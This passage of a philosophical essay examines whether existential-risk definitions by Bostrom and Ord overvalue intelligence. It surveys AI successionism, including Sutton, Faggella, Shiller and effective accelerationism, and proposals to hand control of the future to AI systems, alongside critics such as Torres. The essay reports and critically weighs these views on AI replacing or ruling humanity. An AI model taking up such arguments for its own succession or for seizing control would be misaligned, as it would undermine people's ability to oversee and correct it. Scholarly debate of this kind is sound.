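Bostrom's other important example, from the 2013 paper, is a world where machines have replaced biological intelligence but were built in a way that leaves them without consciousness. Such a world could be rich and powerful but "in a relevant sense uninhabited". The machines might run an efficient economy, explore other planets and prove theorems, but there would be no experience anywhere. Arguably, he says, nobody who matters morally would be there to enjoy the wealth. He also describes less extreme failures, in which there is much less consciousness than there could have been, or huge numbers of minds are far less happy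 than they could have been. Even a world with vast numbers of very happy minds might lack some other crucial ingredient, so he doesn't assume that happiness is sufficient either.

Ord describes a similar danger. In *The Precipice* (2020), he includes among existential catastrophes an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation remains intact but is stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value". His definition of existential risk with Cotton-Barratt doesn't mention intelligence. He thinks humanity is in danger because its power has grown much faster than its wisdom, which suggests that he doesn't treat intelligence as the highest value.

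All these examples keep intelligence and remove something else. They show convincingly that Bostrom and Ord don't think intelligence is sufficient for value. Testing whether they overrate it requires an example that removes intelligence and keeps happiness, such as the imaginary infection that left billions of people content but unable to do science. A utilitarian should say that most of the value in the world would survive the infection, at least while the machinery that fed people kept running. Bostrom's definition, read literally, would class it as an extinction. His examples therefore leave open the charge that he is too quick to think intelligence necessary.

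### Four futures

Bostrom's 2013 definition has one clause on extinction and another on the loss of potential. The table applies them to four imagined futures.

| Future | Intelligence afterwards | Existential catastrophe? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable AI without consciousness replaces humans | Survives | Yes | The word "desirable" in the clause on potential |
| Conscious, flourishing digital minds replace humans | Survives | No, if their future is as good as it seems | Neither clause applies |
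| Humans live on permanently with simple technology | Survives | Yes | The clause on potential, which Bostrom ties to technological maturity |
| Humans die out and another clever species evolves | Disappears, then returns | Yes | The clause on extinction |

The unconscious AI can develop science and technology, so it meets Bostrom's test for being intelligent. He also says that a civilisation of superintelligent machines would count as technologically mature if it could quickly invent whatever technology it lacked. By his definitions, the machines would have become "humanity", and humanity would have reached maturity, although every human being was dead. Bostrom himself classes the case as a flawed realization, which means that humanity survives in his sense but permanently gets only a small part of the value that was possible. One could avoid the strange result by denying that the machines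 are alive, and the clause on extinction would then apply. Most people would want the case to count as a catastrophe, as it does on Bostrom's classification, but the deaths of eight billion people play no part in his reasoning. If the machines could one day build conscious successors, it might not be a catastrophe at all.

If the digital minds are conscious and their lives go well, neither clause applies, and people who would welcome such a replacement can cite the definition in their favour, though not as proof. Bostrom leaves open what makes a future desirable, so someone who thinks that a good future can't begin with a massacre, or must include human beings, could still call this one a catastrophe. It differs from the future with the unconscious AI because its machines are conscious, though the machines might be equally intelligent in both.

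People who live with simple technology are as intelligent as anyone else and could develop science even if they never do, so the loss of intelligence can't be why Bostrom considers their future a catastrophe. His reason is that mature technology could support "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives". Such people also couldn't survive for ever, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable. Under the short definition, someone could reply that a simple life is the most desirable one, but the classification rules out that reply because it depends only on whether humanity reaches technological maturity. Critics are more likely to reject this verdict than any other, but they should object to the importance Bostrom gives to technology.

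The new intelligent species is the hardest case for Bostrom's wording. It comes from the Earth and is intelligent, so it seems to belong to "humanity" as he defines it. Yet he counts every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe, even if some would be relatively benign according to some theories of value. He must therefore be thinking of humans and whatever descends from them. Suppose that crows had acquired language and science a century before the last human died. Intelligent life would have continued without a break, so under the literal wording there would have been no extinction. It is hard to believe that whether an extinction occurred depends on whether the crows acquired these abilities before or after the last human died.

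The definition needs some idea of inheritance to distinguish the crows from digital minds that people had made. The digital minds might carry on human projects and remember who began them, while the crows would start afresh. Adams's view of history as a shared project would explain why this matters. It would also move the definition further from the critics' picture of it, because a bond between generations would have the role that they attribute to intelligence.

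People once assumed that intelligent life would return if it died out. Moynihan, in *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*, traces this confidence to an old belief that every real possibility must eventually come about. In the 1680s, the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle claimed that no species could perish completely in an infinite universe. Denis Diderot thought that if humans were wiped out, evolution would produce the same two-legged animal again after several hundred million years. If they were right, extinction would be temporary. Moynihan argues that nobody could take it seriously as a loss until people stopped believing that nature guarantees the existence of anything valuable.

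### Humans as the only known moral agents

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts humanity at the centre because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. They can ask how things ought to be and act on the answer. *In Optimism Lies Urgency*, Hazel's (2020) review of the book, quotes his phrase "an upwards force" for this ability and describes it as a capacity for imagining justice. If humans died out, as far as anyone knows, nothing would be left that was trying to make the world better. *Ethics of existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki article by Pablo, Leo and MichaelA, quotes a similar observation from the start of a late book by Parfit: "We are the animals that can both understand and respond to reasons."

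The argument depends on the difference between a moral agent, who can act rightly or wrongly, and a moral patient, whom others can wrong. A lion that kills a gazelle does nothing wrong, because lions can't consider whether they should, but the gazelle still suffers. Ord thinks that animals matter a great deal, and he doesn't claim to know whether most of the value in the long-term future will lie in human or animal lives. Humans are important in his argument because only they can act to protect that future, so he describes their value in this role as instrumental. Similarly, if only one person at a lake can swim, the others have a strong reason to want her to stay, even though her life is worth no more than theirs.

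O'Brien (2024) shows that the argument doesn't need any special regard for human lives. He criticises longtermists for neglecting animals, and he assumes that most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness. He still recommends reducing the risk of human extinction, partly because no one else is likely to end that suffering. Someone who thinks a human's pain matters no more than a similar pain in a fox could reach the same conclusion.

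Ord's argument requires some optimism about what moral agents will do. Humans are the only beings who can imagine justice, but they are also the only ones who build factory farms and plan genocides, so they could make the world worse as well as better. Ord writes that people today benefit from countless innovations made by earlier generations, and calls this a "stunning inheritance". Hazel remarks that it can look rather grim from another perspective. She imagines a conversation between Ord and an invented reader called Ann, who has studied postcolonial theory and distrusts anyone who says "we" on behalf of the species. Ann tells Ord that ending inequality takes moral courage rather than time, and he answers that the odds are one in six that humanity will run out of time to show any. This is a good answer, because anybody who wants humanity to repair its injustices, including Ord's critics,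 needs humanity to survive.

Moynihan develops this thought into a theory of what extinction would destroy. He takes from Immanuel Kant the idea that a value is a standard for judging facts, not itself a fact. Broken promises, for example, don't show that promises aren't binding. Beings who hold themselves to a standard can make mistakes, notice them, and do better. Moynihan sees the correction of scientific and moral claims as a single task that no generation finishes. Extinction would end that task, because nobody would be left to make new mistakes or correct old ones. He therefore calls the loss absolute and doesn't measure it in lives or years.

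On this account, humanity's terrible moral record is not a reason to give up. Moynihan describes the human being as "the only known creature capable of being revolted by itself", and he thinks this capacity, rather than anything people have achieved, makes the human project worth continuing. He mainly criticises the pleasure some writers take in the idea of extinction. The Marquis de Sade wrote in 1795 that wiping out the human race would do nature a service. Moynihan replies that nature doesn't want anything. People who think humanity deserves to disappear are judging it by a standard of justice, and as far as anyone knows, only humans have such standards.

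Moynihan's theory avoids the arithmetic that Schuster and Woods dislike, but some of his language would confirm their suspicions. He writes of the "astronomic precarity of intelligence", and says that intelligence is the ability to free oneself from a particular place and time. That comes close to the detached, calculating self they criticise. He also believes that the silence of outer space is a reason for intellect to assert itself on ever larger scales, up to a "Kardashev-scale vocation", which refers to a ranking of civilisations by how much energy they control. His argument about self-correction doesn't lead to that conclusion. The people of a small village can realise that they have treated their widows badly, and change, however little energy they control. A larger civilisation might be harder to destroy, but that is a prudential reason to expand and doesn't make the village's moral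 life less valuable.

Ord's case for preventing extinction is also broader than his argument about moral agency. Pablo and colleagues list five foundations that Ord gives for it in *The Precipice*. An existential catastrophe could kill everyone alive, destroy the future, and betray the past generations who built up what we have. A civilisation that ran such risks would also show a serious lack of patience, prudence and wisdom. Only the fifth foundation, cosmic significance, relies on the possibility that there is no other intelligent life in the universe, so a critic who rejects it still has to answer the other four.

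### Moral reasoning as an ability

Critics can reply to Ord and Moynihan that responding to moral reasons is itself a cognitive ability, which requires memory, foresight and some grasp of how other people feel. The defenders seem to have replaced one cognitive ability with another. Newborn babies and people in the last stage of dementia can't respond to moral reasons, so the defence again excludes the people Colebrook worries about.

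Part of the answer is that moral agency gives people duties but no extra worth. The baby and the man with dementia are moral patients, and an agent who neglected them would be failing at what makes agents important. This is a better answer than Bostrom can give from his footnote alone, because being able to do science doesn't lead anyone to attend to babies.

Moral responsiveness is also less closely connected with cleverness than the critics' answer implies. Hazel cites the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought moral understanding grows out of "little peering efforts of imagination", a slow and mostly unremarkable attempt to see things justly. A woman with a learning disability may be the first person in a room to see that somebody is unhappy, while a brilliant fraudster sees it and thinks only of how to use it. So the people who respond to moral reasons are not simply the most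 intelligent, and some human beings cannot respond to moral reasons at all.

If Ord is right about why humanity matters, "intelligent" is the wrong word in Bostrom's phrase "intelligent life". A species that excelled at counting sand might manage all four achievements in Bostrom's footnote, from language to cumulative culture, without ever having a moral thought. Ord says that if humans give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them too. His argument therefore supports caring about human extinction, but it supports Bostrom's definition only indirectly.

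Distinguishing worth from usefulness also protects animals less in practice than in theory. O'Brien discusses an argument by Nick Beckstead, another longtermist, that reducing the suffering of animals on factory farms is less important than helping people. People who receive help may go on to help others, and the benefits may add up over time, so O'Brien likens helping them to investing capital. On this argument, helping an animal brings no such further benefits. O'Brien replies that abolishing factory farming could spare animals suffering far into the future, and that Beckstead's point is about side effects, so it doesn't show that an animal's well-being matters less in itself.

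But the same reasoning applies among humans. Suppose a hospital can treat only one of two patients in equal pain, a young engineer and a man with a severe cognitive disability. Someone who considered only long-term benefits would probably choose the engineer, even if he sincerely believed that both patients count equally. Most doctors would refuse to choose patients by their usefulness to society. A defender can refuse too, but he needs a principle of fairness, because the claim that intelligence has only instrumental value doesn't justify refusing. Colebrook's concern about disability has more force here than against Bostrom's definition, since people can rank lives in their decisions without ranking them in their theory of value.

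Moral agency may be a means to what is valuable, like the match, or part of it, like the notes. Suppose that unconscious machines looked after billions of contented animals perfectly, and there were no moral agents with experiences of their own. If moral agency were only a means, nothing of value would be missing. Many people would feel that something was, perhaps because they think it good in itself that there are beings who love one another, admit their faults and try to be fair. Moynihan plainly thinks so. Anyone who agrees with him values a kind of life that partly consists of exercising certain mental abilities, so they can't call those abilities a mere condition of value. They still needn't value intelligence wherever it occurs. But the defence is most straightforward for utilitarians, who care about happiness and can in principle do without intelligence altogether.

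Jonas, who thought that humans have a duty to keep responsibility in existence, faces the same difficulty. He distrusted the kind of reasoning from estimates and probabilities that fills Ord's *The Precipice*, but both consider humans special because they can take responsibility for others, and neither thinks that only humans matter morally. *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*, an article on Jonas and the sociologist Bruno Latour, explains that both rejected the belief that only humans are sources of valid moral claims. According to the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, Jonas wanted to secure the integrity of both humanity and living nature.

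Jonas and Ord differ over how much moral agents need to achieve. Jonas would be satisfied if responsible beings continued to live in a habitable world. Ord believes "we have barely begun the ascent", and he measures the loss from an existential catastrophe partly by what humans might have gone on to do. His view gives people more to hope for, but it also makes humanity's importance depend on how well it does a job. A machine might do that job better if it could respond to moral reasons more reliably than people do.

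## The view that machine successors would be enough

Journalists call people who would be content for machines to take humanity's place AI successionists. In September 2025, some of them met at the New York Academy of Sciences to discuss creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the meeting that AI could simply be a tool that helps people flourish. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the organiser, Daniel Faggella, replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, also thinks that successionists are few, but that they have great influence.

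Colebrook accuses Bostrom of wanting to preserve an ability. The accusation may fit some successionists better than him, depending on whether they value a successor's intelligence, consciousness, complexity or well-being.

### Sutton and the age of design

Richard Sutton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for developing reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. His reasons were that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

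The last reason is doubtful among humans, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. It is more plausible between species, as human power over chimpanzees suggests. But even a sound argument that succession is inevitable would only predict it, not show that it is desirable. Sutton accepts that some of the possible outcomes are bad, and he treats how people should feel about succession as a further question.

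He thinks they should feel proud. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligent machine would be a great success in that effort. He also asks his listeners to take "the point of view of the universe", whose history he divides into four stages: dust, stars, life and now designed entities. Plants, animals and people are replicators, and parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works, whereas designers who understood it could change it deliberately and quickly. That description of designers fits present AI poorly, because engineers train large models and then struggle to explain how they work.

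Sutton values intelligence here, above all intelligence that can design more of itself. He doesn't ask whether the designed minds would feel anything, though he may assume they would. At an event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, which suggests he thinks people could wrong them.

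Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as strangers. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a generation of Nazis just because they were kin. Sutton replied that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that a Russian tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was coming. Sutton then warned against entitlement and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, but the same could be said of building a superintelligence, since whoever builds one also decides a great deal about everyone's future.

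Near the end, Sutton said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast, because if nobody can speak for humanity and succession will happen anyway, it will be imposed on the people who don't want it. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) still recommended embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

### Growth, consciousness and welfare

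Effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon and others founded online in 2022, starts instead from thermodynamics. Its founders argue that matter tends to organise itself into structures that capture and use energy, such as life, markets and civilisations. They want to speed this process up, and they profess no special loyalty to biological intelligence. They value growth and complexity, with intelligence as a means to both. Not everyone who adopts the label wants humans to disappear, and many just want faster technological progress. But a physical tendency isn't in itself a reason to speed the process up, just as the energy a forest fire releases isn't a reason to let it burn.

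Faggella, an AI market researcher, defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It must have consciousness and "potentia", Spinoza's term for a being's power to persist and act. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes "potentia" to mean roughly the spark of life, and describes Faggella as believing in a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. An unconscious machine would fail Faggella's test however clever it was. A contented being whose powers had stopped growing would also fail, so Faggella treats capability as much more than a condition of welfare. Colebrook's criticism applies to this view more directly than to Bostrom's definition, because Faggella compares beings by what they can do and become, and wants the lesser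 ones to give way.

The philosopher Derek Shiller published the most careful argument for replacement in 2017, and it doesn't depend on admiring intelligence. He argues that if people can make the world much better for future generations at a fairly small sacrifice to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it. They may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever traits they choose, including traits that make for better lives than any human has. Humans and these creatures would both need the Earth's resources, so Shiller concludes that humans should arrange their own extinction and leave the resources to the artificial creatures. A massacre would demand far more than a small sacrifice, so the natural way to do this would be for people to stop having children.

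The argument holds only if there is too little room for both humans and machines. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so artificial creatures that could live in space would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to humans. A strict maximiser would still want that light, but anyone who gives even slight weight to humanity's survival could let people stay.

The table applies two tests to these views. One keeps intelligence and removes consciousness. The other keeps happiness and removes most of the intelligence.

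| View | Main value | Would a brilliant but unconscious successor be enough? | Would a happy but simple one be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Intelligence and design | Unclear | No |
| Effective accelerationism | Growth and complexity | Apparently | No |
| Faggella | Consciousness and growing powers | No | No |
| Shiller | Welfare | No | Yes, if its life were better than a human's |

Of these writers, only Shiller could make his case without valuing intelligence, yet he argues outright for human extinction. This is a problem for defenders who answer the critics by saying they value good lives rather than intelligence, because other beings might have better lives than humans. Basing moral standing on sentience has a similar result. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on animal and machine minds, raises the possibility that the combined interests of insects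 or future AI systems could outweigh those of humans. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* makes the more general point that anyone who says what determines value must allow that replacing humans might be best.

### AI as a stage in the history of life

Critics such as Schuster and Woods contrast calculation with bodies, care and dependence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, sees no such contrast. He treats intelligence as the ability to predict, and thinks living things have been getting better at predicting since life began. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he describes AI as another manifestation of life.

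Agüera y Arcas relies on a theory by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who identified eight major transitions in evolution. In each, smaller units that could once reproduce alone join into a larger one that reproduces as a whole. The units divide the work between them, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. For example, single cells became animals, and solitary insects formed colonies. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities and industry to the list, and thinks AI may be the latest transition, a partnership between people and machines. He also argues that language models are human intelligence, because engineers make them by compressing what humans have collectively written.

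On this account, societies become more interdependent and fragile as they become more intelligent, so nobody resembles the detached, calculating self. Agüera y Arcas compares New Yorkers with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who can walk into the jungle naked and come out three days later with food. If a nuclear explosion in space destroyed US electronics, the Pirahã wouldn't notice, while huge numbers of Americans would soon die.

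Agüera y Arcas observes that in the better-documented transitions, the older forms of life survived. Bacteria still exist alongside complex cells, and solitary insects alongside ants. This is some comfort to anyone who fears replacement, but the survivors he lists stayed outside the new arrangement, and the units that joined it became parts. He writes that city people can no more survive alone than a single cell of a human body can. A cell also doesn't control what the body does. The transition to human societies is less reassuring than the earlier ones, because chimpanzees survive in shrinking forests and the Neanderthals are extinct.

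His account explains how AI could continue the history of life, but does not show that this would be good. Parasites are also alive, so being alive does not by itself make something valuable. Someone could accept all of his biology and still prefer a future with people in it.

### Where existential-risk researchers stand

People who work on existential risk disagree about whether AI should replace humans. Three of their views are easy to confuse: that AI should replace humans, that AI should govern while humans live on, and that humans should share the world with other minds and keep control of their own affairs.

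Nina Panickssery, an AI safety researcher, rejects replacement in *Why I am not a successionist*. She accepts that humans may evolve into something else, as their ape ancestors did, but she compares replacement by AI to chimpanzees farming llamas for meat until the llamas become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. The llamas may be better in every way, but the chimpanzees have no reason to want to be replaced. Panickssery would rather have human descendants spread slowly, even if that meant less total happiness. If extinction were nearly certain anyway, she thinks a worthy successor would be better than nothing. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) similarly argues that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve it, but that a successor might pass that value on if some disaster made extinction likely.

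Others would accept successors only on certain conditions. The blogger Scott Alexander, an influential writer on AI risk, asks in *Should The Future Be Human?* whether AIs would be conscious, whether they would be distinct individuals, and whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. He doesn't expect all of this to come automatically with intelligence. A machine whose only goal was to make paper clips would still study physics, because physics would help it make more of them, but it might have no use for music. The cosmologist Martin Rees, a founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, believes that humanity is a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. He discussed this belief on Faggella's podcast, in an episode titled *Martin Rees* and subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

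The research group Forethought has published a case for handing control to AIs that pursue the good, whatever the good turns out to be. The result might seem alien to people today. But human values will probably change greatly anyway, and the future may go badly if people keep control, so the handover only has to turn out better than human control would. People could also agree to divide the universe, keeping the nearby region for present values and leaving the distant parts to whatever is most valuable. This division would suit Panickssery better than Shiller's plan, although it requires trusting the AIs to keep the agreement.

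By late 2026 such a handover had become controversial. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes a man at a leading AI company who expects a superintelligence, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule people permanently. The man called this "not my preferred outcome" but saw no alternative and feared extinction more. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Such figures depend heavily on whether they count people who are merely resigned to one, like the man Teslo quotes. Williams also reports that Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had just denied that he or his company favours a handover. Williams doubts the denial because of Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

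Bostrom's writing since 2024 doesn't call for replacing humans, but it doesn't put human interests above everything else either. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he suggests that beings far more powerful than humans may already exist elsewhere and may have norms that newcomers ought to respect. If so, it could be selfish and unwise to care only about the welfare of humans and other earthly beings, or to insist that human norms prevail no matter what. He thinks people may have reason to build a superintelligence that would be a good citizen of this wider society.

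A 2026 paper by Bostrom on when to build superintelligence starts from almost the opposite position, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares the project to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive will die without it, and a superintelligence might cure ageing, so he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe could be worth taking. He adopts this perspective for the sake of argument and doesn't withdraw his earlier concern for future generations. But the two perspectives can lead to opposite conclusions about the same gamble, and intelligence has no final value in the later one, where people want superintelligence because they want to live.

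### What "avoiding extinction" can conceal

Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the word "successionist" hides how widespread the wish to replace humanity is. Torres distinguishes successionists, who would let newly made machines displace people, from those who want to become posthuman themselves, for example by copying their minds into computers. Many in the second group strongly oppose AI successionism, but in Torres's view they still want posthumans to replace the biological species and disagree with successionists only about which posthumans should do so.

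Some who hold this view say that ordinary humans could live on beside the posthumans. Torres finds this implausible, because humans would be useless to the posthumans and would take up resources. But being useless wouldn't by itself rule out survival. People look after elderly parents who no longer work, and humans would need few resources, as the figure for sunlight shows. Their survival would depend on whether the posthumans cared about them, and the way humans treat less powerful animals gives Torres some grounds for pessimism.

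Torres also reports that Yudkowsky compared keeping biological humans in a posthuman world to deliberately having a disabled child. If the report is accurate, Yudkowsky extended a judgement about disabled lives to all human lives, as Colebrook says people do. The remark supports her argument about disability better than the wording of Bostrom's definition does, although it is evidence about only one man.

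In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) calls the wider project "digital eugenics" and considers it more radical than the older kind, which favoured some groups within the species. One piece of evidence is an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when a journalist asked whether the human race should endure. He then said yes and explained that he wanted technology to transform people's hearts, minds and bodies, so the hesitation alone is weak evidence. Elon Musk was more direct in October 2026, when he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) notes that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people.

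The charge of concealment is strongest where it concerns definitions. In another 2025 analysis, Torres points out that a superintelligence that killed everyone could count as "humanity" in Bostrom's sense. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must avoid extinction even if one hopes to keep *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it. Torres had earlier complained, in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, that most people take "existential risk" to mean everyone dying, while the technical term also covers failure to reach a posthuman future.

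Researchers state these definitions openly in their published papers, but a minister who reads a warning about extinction probably won't look them up. To find out where an adviser stands, the minister could ask whether it would be a success if, in five hundred years, no biological humans were alive but their successors were thriving.

Torres mainly asks what would be bad about extinction by superintelligence if the machine had no moral value of its own. All three families of views on extinction imply that a violent attack would be terrible. If the machine instead persuaded everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, the views would differ just as they do about any other voluntary extinction. If it killed everybody instantly and painlessly, equivalence theorists would disagree among themselves, because some accept the Greek philosopher Epicurus's view that death can't harm the person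 who dies.

Torres adds that human extinction could be worse than any other catastrophe of the same size, because people in trouble comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, and in this case that would be false. None of this requires a view about intelligence. Torres can oppose a lethal superintelligence because it would kill people, whereas someone who wants only a worthy successor must first ask what the machine is like.

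### The reasons people give in public

In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined how people argue about AI risk in public. They used several language models to extract guests' arguments from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

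The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for where their reasoning diverged. About 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. The guests mostly disagreed about whether people can control advanced AI, and assumed that extinction would be bad.

A small group of arguments concerned whether AI would be humanity's protector or its successor. The most common pessimistic reason, which six speakers gave in seven chains of reasoning, was that AI would make humans obsolete and become the dominant species. Two speakers argued, in three chains, that the end of all intelligent life would remove every conscious mind and, with it, all value. Intelligence is only a condition of value in this argument, as the defenders say, though the speakers overlooked other animals that might still be conscious.

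Some optimists and pessimists both expected machines to repair themselves, survive in space and outlast biological humans. They disagreed about whether this would be good, which no forecast could settle. In four chains, speakers welcomed the prospect because machines could carry life from Earth and a human legacy to other planets even if people died. In two others, speakers considered it a loss. One speaker thought extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because an AI would probably have some higher purpose and keep the universe interesting.

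The study counted arguments made by guests on one podcast, who don't represent the public, so it doesn't show how many people hold each view. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, a higher share than for any other kind of premise. They used models to try to fill in these judgements, but a guest's unstated assumption that only human beings matter, or that any intelligent being would do, might have been hard to detect.

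### Worth that doesn't depend on ability

In January 2025 two Vatican offices issued *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. They warned against valuing people for the work they can do. They wrote that a person's worth depends on the dignity of being created in the image of God, not on skills, cognitive achievements or success, and that an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person all keep that dignity in full. *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente* describes Pope Francis and his successor, Leo XIV, as worried about the prospect of a posthuman superintelligence.

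If worth doesn't depend on ability, a more able machine has no claim to take a human being's place. This answers Faggella, and it protects the severely disabled people whom Kittay defends without requiring her to explain why having a human mother matters. But it depends on a belief in God that many people on both sides don't share. It is also a weaker reply to Shiller, who could grant that everyone alive has equal dignity and still propose that the next generation consist of happier machines, since nobody would lose any dignity by not being born.

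Shiller's opponents need a reason to want humans to continue even if something else might live better. Panickssery's llama example suggests a non-religious one. Caring about something usually includes wanting it to last, and people don't stop wanting this whenever they hear of something better. For example, Welsh speakers teach their children Welsh without believing it is better than English.

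## Whether genocide is a lesser catastrophe

A language or a people can die out while humanity survives. Colebrook objects that Bostrom's definition makes such a loss "merely" genocide, and Bostrom did rank genocide below extinction. In his 2002 paper, he sorts risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would fare), and gives one example for each combination.

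| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom calls a risk "terminal" if it would annihilate its targets, or cripple them so badly that they could never again live the sort of life they aspire to. For one person, death and a life sentence in prison are both terminal. For a people, his examples are permanent enslavement and genocide, and he adds in brackets that "this happened to several Indian nations". He therefore gives genocide the same intensity as human extinction, and ranks it lower only because it affects one people instead of everyone.

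"Endurable" means that the targets can recover or find ways to cope. Bostrom warns that an endurable global risk may still be very serious, and that being endurable does not make it acceptable. He says a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be "extremely horrible", yet humanity could eventually recover from it. He also notes that it could be terminal for the ethnic groups it persecuted, so one event can belong in two places in the table.

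### "Mere ripples"

The most disputed passage in the paper comes shortly afterwards. Bostrom lists familiar disasters, from poisonous food and car accidents to smallpox, the Black Death and both world wars. People learned to deal with these by trial and error because enough of them survived each time. The passage is meant to show that nobody can learn from extinction this way. But Bostrom adds that even the worst of these events, though tragic for the people immediately affected, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind. He says they did not significantly change the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or determine the long-term fate of the species.

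Genocide is not on the list by name, but the list includes the Second World War, during which the Holocaust took place, and smallpox, which killed a large share of the native population of the Americas. The passage became so notorious that Beard and Torres took the title of their history of the field from it.

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom makes a similar comparison with a graph of the world's population over the previous century. He observes that the Spanish flu, the world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on it, except perhaps as a brief, barely visible slowing of growth. His argument doesn't need the graph, since it rests on the lost future and not on a sudden drop in population.

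How flat the line looks depends on whom the graph counts. The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the people then alive, and the world's population was growing by that number every few months. A graph of the world's Jewish population would fall from about 16.6 million in 1939 to about 11 million in 1945, and would still be below its 1939 level today. Bostrom's graph is also accurate, but nobody had disputed that the murder of a third of the world's Jews changed the total number of human beings very little.

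His claim about the long-term fate of the species is also less secure than it looks, because a disaster that humanity survives can lead to one that destroys it. In the same part of the 2002 paper, he says that the first human-made existential risk was the test of the atomic bomb, which some people feared would ignite the atmosphere, and that the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War were a much greater one. The United States built the bomb because of the Second World War. If nuclear weapons ever destroy humanity, that war will have had much to do with it.

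### Whether the comparison belittles the victims

Schuster and Woods told The Good Robot that the field's early philosophical model treats past genocides as what they called "blips" on the way to greater intelligence. They think the language philosophers in the field use is offensive, even to people whom such violence has never touched. They also find it strange to imagine an extinction in the distant future and then use it to make colonial genocide, which actually happened, seem less significant.

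In a 2009 essay, Bostrom similarly called a collapse from which civilisation might recover "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres quoted the phrase in a 2021 essay against longtermism. Balwit (2021), then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, replied in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that Torres had left out the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggests that, as far as our attitudes are concerned, "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". Balwit argues more broadly that ranking one disaster above another doesn't imply indifference to the smaller one, just as calling one horrible event a genocide and another a murder doesn't imply that murder is fine.

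Torres, in *A Harmful Idea*, answered Balwit almost line by line and objected that the words "unimaginably bad" play almost no role in Bostrom's thought, unlike "existential risk" or maxipok. That is true of his calculations. But the sentence is about attitudes, and Torres's readers had no way of knowing that Bostrom regarded such a collapse as a horror. A hospital administrator can record that a fire killed fewer people than an epidemic and still grieve for the people who died in it.

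Balwit's reply answers the charge of indifference better than the complaint about wording, because "mere" belittles a thing rather than measuring its size. In the passage about ripples, Bostrom also writes as though the tragedy were confined to the people immediately affected. Hannah Arendt disagreed with that view in her book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, one of the organisers of the Holocaust. She argued that the murder of the Jews was a crime against humanity, committed on the body of the Jewish people, because genocide is "an attack upon human diversity as such". If she was right, it injured everyone else too. Someone can agree with her and still believe that extinction would be worse.

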